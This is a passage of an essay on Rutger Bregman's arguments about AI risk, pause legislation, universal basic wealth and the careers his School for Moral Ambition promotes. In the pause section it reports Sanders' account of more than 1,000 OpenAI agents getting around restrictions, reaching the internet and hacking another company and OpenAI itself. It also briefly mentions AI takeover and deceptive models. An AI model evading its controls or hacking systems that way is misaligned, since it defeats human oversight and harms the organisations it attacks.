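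Other critics accept the danger but doubt that it would arrive this way. When Drago and Laine posted *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI able to do every job would already be dangerous enough to escape control. Another thought AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely to lead to disaster than the slow loss of economic power. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying get easier as people's economic role shrinks. That seems right, and it makes the curse more useful for explaining why democracies would become fragile than for predicting how they would fall. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes a similar scenario seriously but calls it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Bregman seems to think it much more likely, since he says the bargain "could very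 well dissolve".

### Build, don't ban

Bregman admits to an impulse to stop AI, but says a moratorium doesn't work. He argues that if California blocks data centres, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas blocks them, in Abu Dhabi. If the democracies stop, they "hand the future to autocracies". He calls this kind of refusal the left's version of climate denial.

Bregman wants three things instead, "at minimum". One is much more AI expertise inside government. His model is Britain's AI Security Institute, which he says evaluates frontier models "the way the FDA evaluates new drugs". The comparison overstates the institute's power, because the FDA can keep a drug off the American market but the institute can't forbid a company to release a model.

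He also wants treaties like those that followed the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb in 1949. He concedes that those treaties were imperfect. They also took a long time. The two superpowers first signed limits on nuclear tests in 1963 and on missiles in 1972, and their arsenals grew enormously in the meantime.

His last remedy, and the one most likely to annoy his allies, is that "the free world has to build." By his figures, the United States owns 74% of the world's compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), China 14% and Europe less than 7%. He fears that European workers will lose their jobs while the profits go to American companies that Europe barely taxes, and that the money for healthcare and pensions will then disappear. He says Europe has some leverage because nobody could produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML.

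This would probably add only a little to the race he fears. Europe could double its share of compute and still be far behind the United States, and it could use the chips to run existing models instead of training more powerful ones. The research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. But a European frontier lab would be one more competitor to bring into any treaty. And if American companies owned the new data centres, Europe would gain some legal authority over them but little control of the technology.

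### Wealth without work

In *Utopia for Realists* Bregman wanted a basic income and a fifteen-hour working week. He now wants a working week of zero hours and "universal basic wealth", which would give every citizen an automatic stake in their society's productive infrastructure. He argues that productivity has long been high enough for much shorter hours, but that shareholders and other owners captured the gains.

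Bregman looks forward to "full unemployment", which is hard to reconcile with the theory he has just borrowed from Drago and Laine. They want technology that helps people do valuable work, because they think people who are no longer needed will lose their power. If rights rest on being needed, a population living on dividends has lost its bargaining power, and the state could cut the dividends.

Alaska's governor already did this in 2016, when he cut the yearly payment roughly in half to deal with a budget deficit. Ownership might still work if the law made the stake very hard to take away. Norway's oil fund, worth over $300,000 per citizen, shows that a democracy can save on that scale. But the institutions would have to exist before people lost their leverage. That makes this the most urgent of his proposals, although he introduces it only after his three remedies.

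### The case for stopping

Bregman was arguing against a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced in March 2026, which would halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends the bill on grounds close to his own, the danger of unregulated AI in the hands of "tech oligarchs", and argues that only federal legislation could work. A federal law would at least stop companies from avoiding the halt by moving from California to Texas. The bill also included export controls on advanced chips, meant to deal with places like Abu Dhabi.

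Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September, went further. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow a government. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The act's definition is very broad and might cover models already on sale.

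Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, bases his case on loss of control. He describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions, reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and hacked into another company and then OpenAI itself. He argues that if the companies can't control what they have already built, society shouldn't let them build something more powerful. His Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or delay if safety fell behind, but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up.

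A pause may also be more practical than Bregman allows. Wiblin thinks the US government could easily stop the race if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary skills and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines. Bregman makes a similar point about ASML to show that democracies have power. If democracies can use the chip supply to bargain, they can also use it to make a pause harder to evade. The main difficulty is China, which has its own compute. A pause there would need the sort of treaty that Bregman already wants.

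Supporters of a pause must also say what it is for. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping now could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). The bill would use the pause to give a regulator time to start work, which is at least compatible with Bregman's wish for more expertise in government.

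By autumn, the demand for restraint no longer came only from the left. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the labs to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed on (Goertzel, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, 2026). Amodei later proposed legislation, which safety experts warned would still allow dangerous progress (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Bregman's charge that people who want to stop are refusing to engage with the technology was already harsh in June, and it hardly fits people who run frontier labs.

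In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of labs and governments decide how fast to develop frontier AI. This would address Bregman's worry about power more directly than a slowdown on terms set by the companies.

Bregman can answer the charge that he predicted mass resistance and then opposed its demands. In the lecture he warned of something as drastic as Prohibition but didn't recommend it, and the temperance campaigners also fought for taxes and licences. A mass movement could push for safety standards and a share of the wealth, as he asks. But he can't choose its demands, and a halt is much easier to campaign for than state capacity.

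Bregman still seems to oppose a moratorium in his November essay. The requests Foster reports from the end of the video version include protest but not a halt. The danger Bregman now puts first is AI that no human can understand or control. That weakens his case against stopping, because such a system would be dangerous whether a democracy or an autocracy built it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which he retells in the essay, the leading lab continues because China is close behind, and he gave nearly the same reason in June for not stopping.

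## What does he ask talented people to do?

Bregman wants more AI expertise in government, which requires people to leave other jobs. He works full-time at The School for Moral Ambition, persuading people to do that. He believes that ambitious people mostly want status, and that societies can change what earns it. His favourite example is Thomas Clarkson, who entered a Cambridge essay contest about slavery because he wanted the prize, and then spent 61 years campaigning for abolition. People therefore don't have to be saints to have moral ambition, which The School for Moral Ambition's *Rutger Bregman Explains* (2024) describes as wanting to be one of the best, "but measured by different standards of success".

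### The Bermuda Triangle of talent

Bregman takes this phrase from a friend who studied at Oxford. It refers to consulting, finance and corporate law, which he thinks take many of the most able graduates. In *Power to Truth*, by Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, he adds technology ventures that work like new addictions, such as gambling. *Some of the most talented people here are solving problems that don't matter*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes a physicist who tunes AI models for high-frequency trading and who argues that investment would be harder without people like him. Bregman accepted that such work usually has some value, but his complaint was about what the physicist could have done instead.

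That argument is hard to answer by defending banks, but it assumes the physicist could find better work. As a student, he spent much of his time trying and failing to get enough computing power for his experiments. The trading firm gave him far more, and some talented people go into finance because it pays for the equipment they need.

The School for Moral Ambition's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that 58% of Harvard's 2022 graduates went into consulting, finance or tech. This is plausible. Cherwell cites annual surveys by the Harvard Crimson in which about 40% of graduates who went straight into a job chose finance or consulting, which would leave about 18% for tech. But if the School's figure also covers only those graduates, it leaves out everyone who went on to medical school or a doctorate. If seven in ten graduates took jobs at once, 58% of them would be about 41% of the class. The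 figure also includes careers that may not be wasted, since "tech" covers medical software as well as gambling apps.

Bregman's evidence for a change in values is better. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that about half of American first-year students in the late 1960s thought making money was among their most important goals, and that around 90% do now. Cherwell gives about 40% and 85% for what seems to be the same survey, so he has the size of the rise about right. Oxford is a less convincing case. Only 12% of its graduates who take jobs immediately go into finance or insurance, and 81% of recent graduates in work say their jobs feel meaningful. (A job can feel meaningful without doing much for anyone else, of course.)

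His advice to students is less strict than his rhetoric. At Stanford he suggested that they find friends who care about doing good, and publicly pledge either to give away part of their future income or to leave consulting after a fixed time. He said he had become more interested in "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to fund good work, as Friedrich Engels did to support Karl Marx. He has pledged to donate 10% of his own income.

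Promises to leave are easy to break. Simon van Teutem, who interviewed 212 people for a book on the Bermuda Triangle, told Cherwell that everyone says they will stay for two or three years, but then their salaries double and they take on mortgages. A public pledge might help, but the salary and the mortgage would still be reasons to stay.

### Sizable, solvable and sorely overlooked

The School looks for problems that are sizable, solvable and sorely overlooked. Bregman's example is climate change, which threatens billions of people and has good solutions, but many people already work on it. Food causes about 20% of emissions and far fewer people work on it, so the School chose food.

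The test comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists usually call the three factors scale, tractability and neglectedness, and sometimes multiply them to estimate the value of one more worker. Scale is then the good done by solving 1% of a problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem solved when the workforce grows by 1%, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one person enlarges the workforce. Neglect matters so much because one recruit adds 1% to a field of a hundred people but only 0.01% to a field of ten thousand.

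The School for Moral Ambition's *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* asks where "talented generalists" can achieve most. That question led the School to tobacco, which kills more than eight million people a year and which governments already know how to fight. Bregman said the choice surprised him. He stresses that researchers select the causes, not him, although the School's management makes the final decision.

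The School for Moral Ambition's main programme is a seven-month policy fellowship. Fellows train for one month and then spend six at a campaign group or think tank, often in Brussels, on a stipend of around $5,000 a month. According to the school's *Revolutionize your career*, applicants need at least five years' experience in a field such as law, consulting or communications, but they don't need experience in the cause they will work on.

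### Has he asked anyone to work on AI?

Bregman doesn't appear to have directly urged people to build careers in AI safety or governance, or to have told them not to join a frontier lab. The closest thing to such an appeal is a September newsletter, *If you've lost hope in this generation, watch this five-minute video* (Bregman, 2026), which invites students to apply for summer fellowships on "the most important causes of our time". AI safety is the last of its four examples, after lead poisoning, child poverty and factory farming. The School's FAQ also lists AI safety, with climate change and inequality, among the problems that deserve students' talent.

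In his June essay, Bregman urges countries to build up "way, way more AI expertise and talent" inside government, but he doesn't tell readers where to apply. He ends by asking readers to vote, push their governments and demand safety standards. One reader commented that they felt like a deer in headlights and asked, "what can each of us actually do?" In November, Bregman admitted that he used to think AI safety researchers were wasting their talent, which implies that he no longer does. But the requests Foster reports from the end of his video don't include a change of career.

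The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced its November 2025 interview with Bregman by asking whether it is moral to build a technology that could save the world or destroy it. The introduction doesn't give his answer.

Bregman now tells people to panic about the danger from AI, and he has asked them for votes and donations, but he has hardly asked them to devote their careers to it. This is odd, given his own theory of how people come to do good. He often cites a study of people who sheltered Jews during the Second World War, which found that 96% of those who were asked to help said yes. Those in hiding presumably approached people they trusted, so the figure can't be used to predict how a stranger would respond to a newsletter. But Bregman concludes from it that courage often begins with a request, and he calls his whole book an attempt to ask.

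The School's programmes are further behind on AI than his statements are. Its four policy fellowship programmes in 2026 covered food, tax and tobacco, but not AI. The only sign of change later that year was that its student fellowships expanded from Harvard to Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford. With twelve places on each campus, they could send about 60 students a year to ten-week internships.

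AI has a small part in what Bregman asks talented people to do. In *U.S. University Fellowships*, the School gives climate change, wealth inequality and global health as examples of problems for students to work on, but not AI safety. Its host organisations include Save the Children, the coconut-water company Vita Coco and AI Plan, though it isn't clear from the name whether AI Plan works on safety. Bregman said in 2025 that the School might eventually cover eight to ten causes, so it could add AI.

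### AI safety by the School's own test

Bregman doesn't seem to have published an assessment of AI safety by these criteria, so the one that follows is not his.

AI safety is clearly a sizable problem. If he is even partly right about engineered pathogens, rogue systems or the loss of democratic bargaining power, few problems are larger. The probability of the worst outcomes is very uncertain, but even a modest chance of them is serious.

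AI risk is much less clearly solvable than smoking. Countries that took strong measures against tobacco saw smoking fall sharply, whereas nobody has shown how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers. But parts of the problem are manageable. Researchers can train deceptive models to learn how to detect them, and build filters that block dangerous requests. Governments can test models before release. The School could hardly reject AI for being difficult, since it has already accepted hard problems such as a global tax on billionaires, which Bregman expects to take a generation or two. He also admires the British abolitionists for their perseverance, and points out that only one of their society's twelve founders lived to see slavery end across the empire. AI may not allow that much time, though. In June he expected its decisive period to last five to ten years.

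Whether AI safety is sorely overlooked depends on the kind of work. Voters, senators and super PACs all paid attention to AI in 2026, but people who can do safety work still seem scarce. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in its guide *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that the field "urgently needs diverse expertise", including in policy and operations. In an online discussion, Marais singles out the claim that AI safety now lacks talent more than money. Neither is strong evidence, since a charity that recruits for a field has reason to call it short of people.

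A field can also be short of workers while many applicants can't get in. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in law, consulting, technology and similar fields found moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. The School recruits people like these, and it already knows how to give them a salary, training and a first placement.

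On balance, AI governance passes the test about as well as tax does. Technical research passes less easily, because it mostly needs specialists and the School looks for generalists. A fellowship that placed experienced lawyers and civil servants in bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute would suit the School and supply some of the expertise that Bregman says governments lack.

### Should careful people join a frontier lab?

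Bregman's critique of wasted talent applies to people such as consultants, who may be wasting ten years on work that hardly matters. It is little help to someone with a job offer from Anthropic or OpenAI, because he thinks a frontier lab's work matters enormously. He sees a danger that talented people will speed it up.

People who favour joining AI companies argue that someone has to make the models safer, and that employees can study them earlier and more closely than outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, listed jobs at AI companies among valuable careers on his blog Cold Takes, but noted "major pros and cons". Employees can also influence a company's politics. OpenAI's staff helped end Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, probably more than the boycott did.

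Opponents reply that skilled staff speed up the race whatever their motives, and lose their independence. A safer model is also easier to sell, so even safety work can bring in money for the next, more powerful one. Employees who own shares have another reason not to call for a halt. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams (not the philosopher Dan Williams) argues that effective altruists have lost their distance from the AI industry and are too willing to let AI take charge of the future. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time among the people who build these systems. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, some of them think their technology might kill everyone but keep building it.

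Much of the dispute is about who would otherwise take the job. People who join labs often say that someone else would do the work if they refused. If the replacement would be just as good, joining adds little to either the race or safety. The case for joining is strongest for people who would act differently from their replacements, for instance by refusing to approve a release. But they would have to stay willing to do so after years of high pay and loyalty to colleagues, and van Teutem's account of the banks suggests that many wouldn't. Bregman's advice about pledges might help here too. New employees could write down what would make them resign and tell their friends.

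Bregman's praise of Anthropic leaves him between the two sides. He credited its decision to hold back Mythos to conscience inside the company, which favours joining, because that conscience depends on people with scruples working there. But he added that conscience is not a policy, which favours working for a regulator that can bind every lab. He could believe, without contradiction, that Anthropic behaves better than OpenAI and that a careful person would still do more good in government. He hasn't said so, and a student who took his March article as career advice might reasonably conclude that Anthropic was a good place to work.

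### Elitism and effective altruism

Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025) says Bregman's call for personal morality becomes "a shallow exercise in self-help". He partly agrees. He told The Great Simplification that the book is "a little bit of a self-help book" and that he wrote it first for himself. He rejects the charge of elitism that the review's title implies. In Prospect's *Brief Encounter*, he says anyone can be morally ambitious and mentions that Rosa Parks was a seamstress and Nelson Mandela a security guard. He adds that the gifted and wealthy have an extra duty to use their privilege, and says he talks about Harvard graduates so often because he is angry with them.

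This is a better defence of the idea than of the School. Anyone can join the School's free discussion groups, called circles, and its community has more than 25,000 members, but the paid places go to very few people. The School says its policy fellowships value skills over credentials, while its student fellowships are open only to people already admitted to one of five highly selective universities. John McAndrew, a reader of the September newsletter, suggested that people excluded from power might have a better claim to this kind of leadership, because they know where the system has failed.

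Bregman's best defence of recruiting elite graduates is the example of Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who inspired the School. Bregman says that a third of Harvard Law School once applied to work for Nader, and that Nader's group influenced more than two dozen federal laws. If elite graduates have that much influence, it makes sense to recruit them. The argument is especially good for AI, because a regulator needs people who can keep up with the companies' experts.

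Religion & Liberty Online, a publication of the conservative Acton Institute, objects that Bregman relies on top-down, centrally planned policy and neglects civil society. The work of METR, a nonprofit, gives this objection some support, since METR produced the best outside evidence on Anthropic's acceleration without being part of any government. But it could do so only because Anthropic gave it access, which a regulator could demand. The blogger Louwrentius (2026), in *I Think Rutger Bregman & the School for Moral Ambition Are Full of Shit*, writes as a disappointed supporter who had cheered Bregman's speech at Davos.

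Effective altruists mostly complain that he has taken their ideas and sends people elsewhere. *Thoughts on Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*, a post on their online forum, notes that the book directs readers to his own School and gives 80,000 Hours a single footnote. In *Effective altruism is stumbling*, a discussion of his criticisms of the movement, one commenter says much of what he proposes is "really EA!" Bregman told The Great Simplification that the movement had taught him the power of choosing priorities, but that it had probably earned its recent bad press, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He also says he doesn't want any single measure of good to rule his life.

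Effective altruists were already worried about AI when Bregman still thought research on its risks was a waste. He adopted their method years before he accepted what is now their best-known conclusion. Because of this delay, the School has avoided the close ties with AI companies that Connor Williams criticises. It says it makes no sponsorship deals with companies, but it does accept corporate donations in return for talks and workshops. If it starts an AI fellowship, it will have to decide whether frontier labs may pay for a talk or host a fellow.
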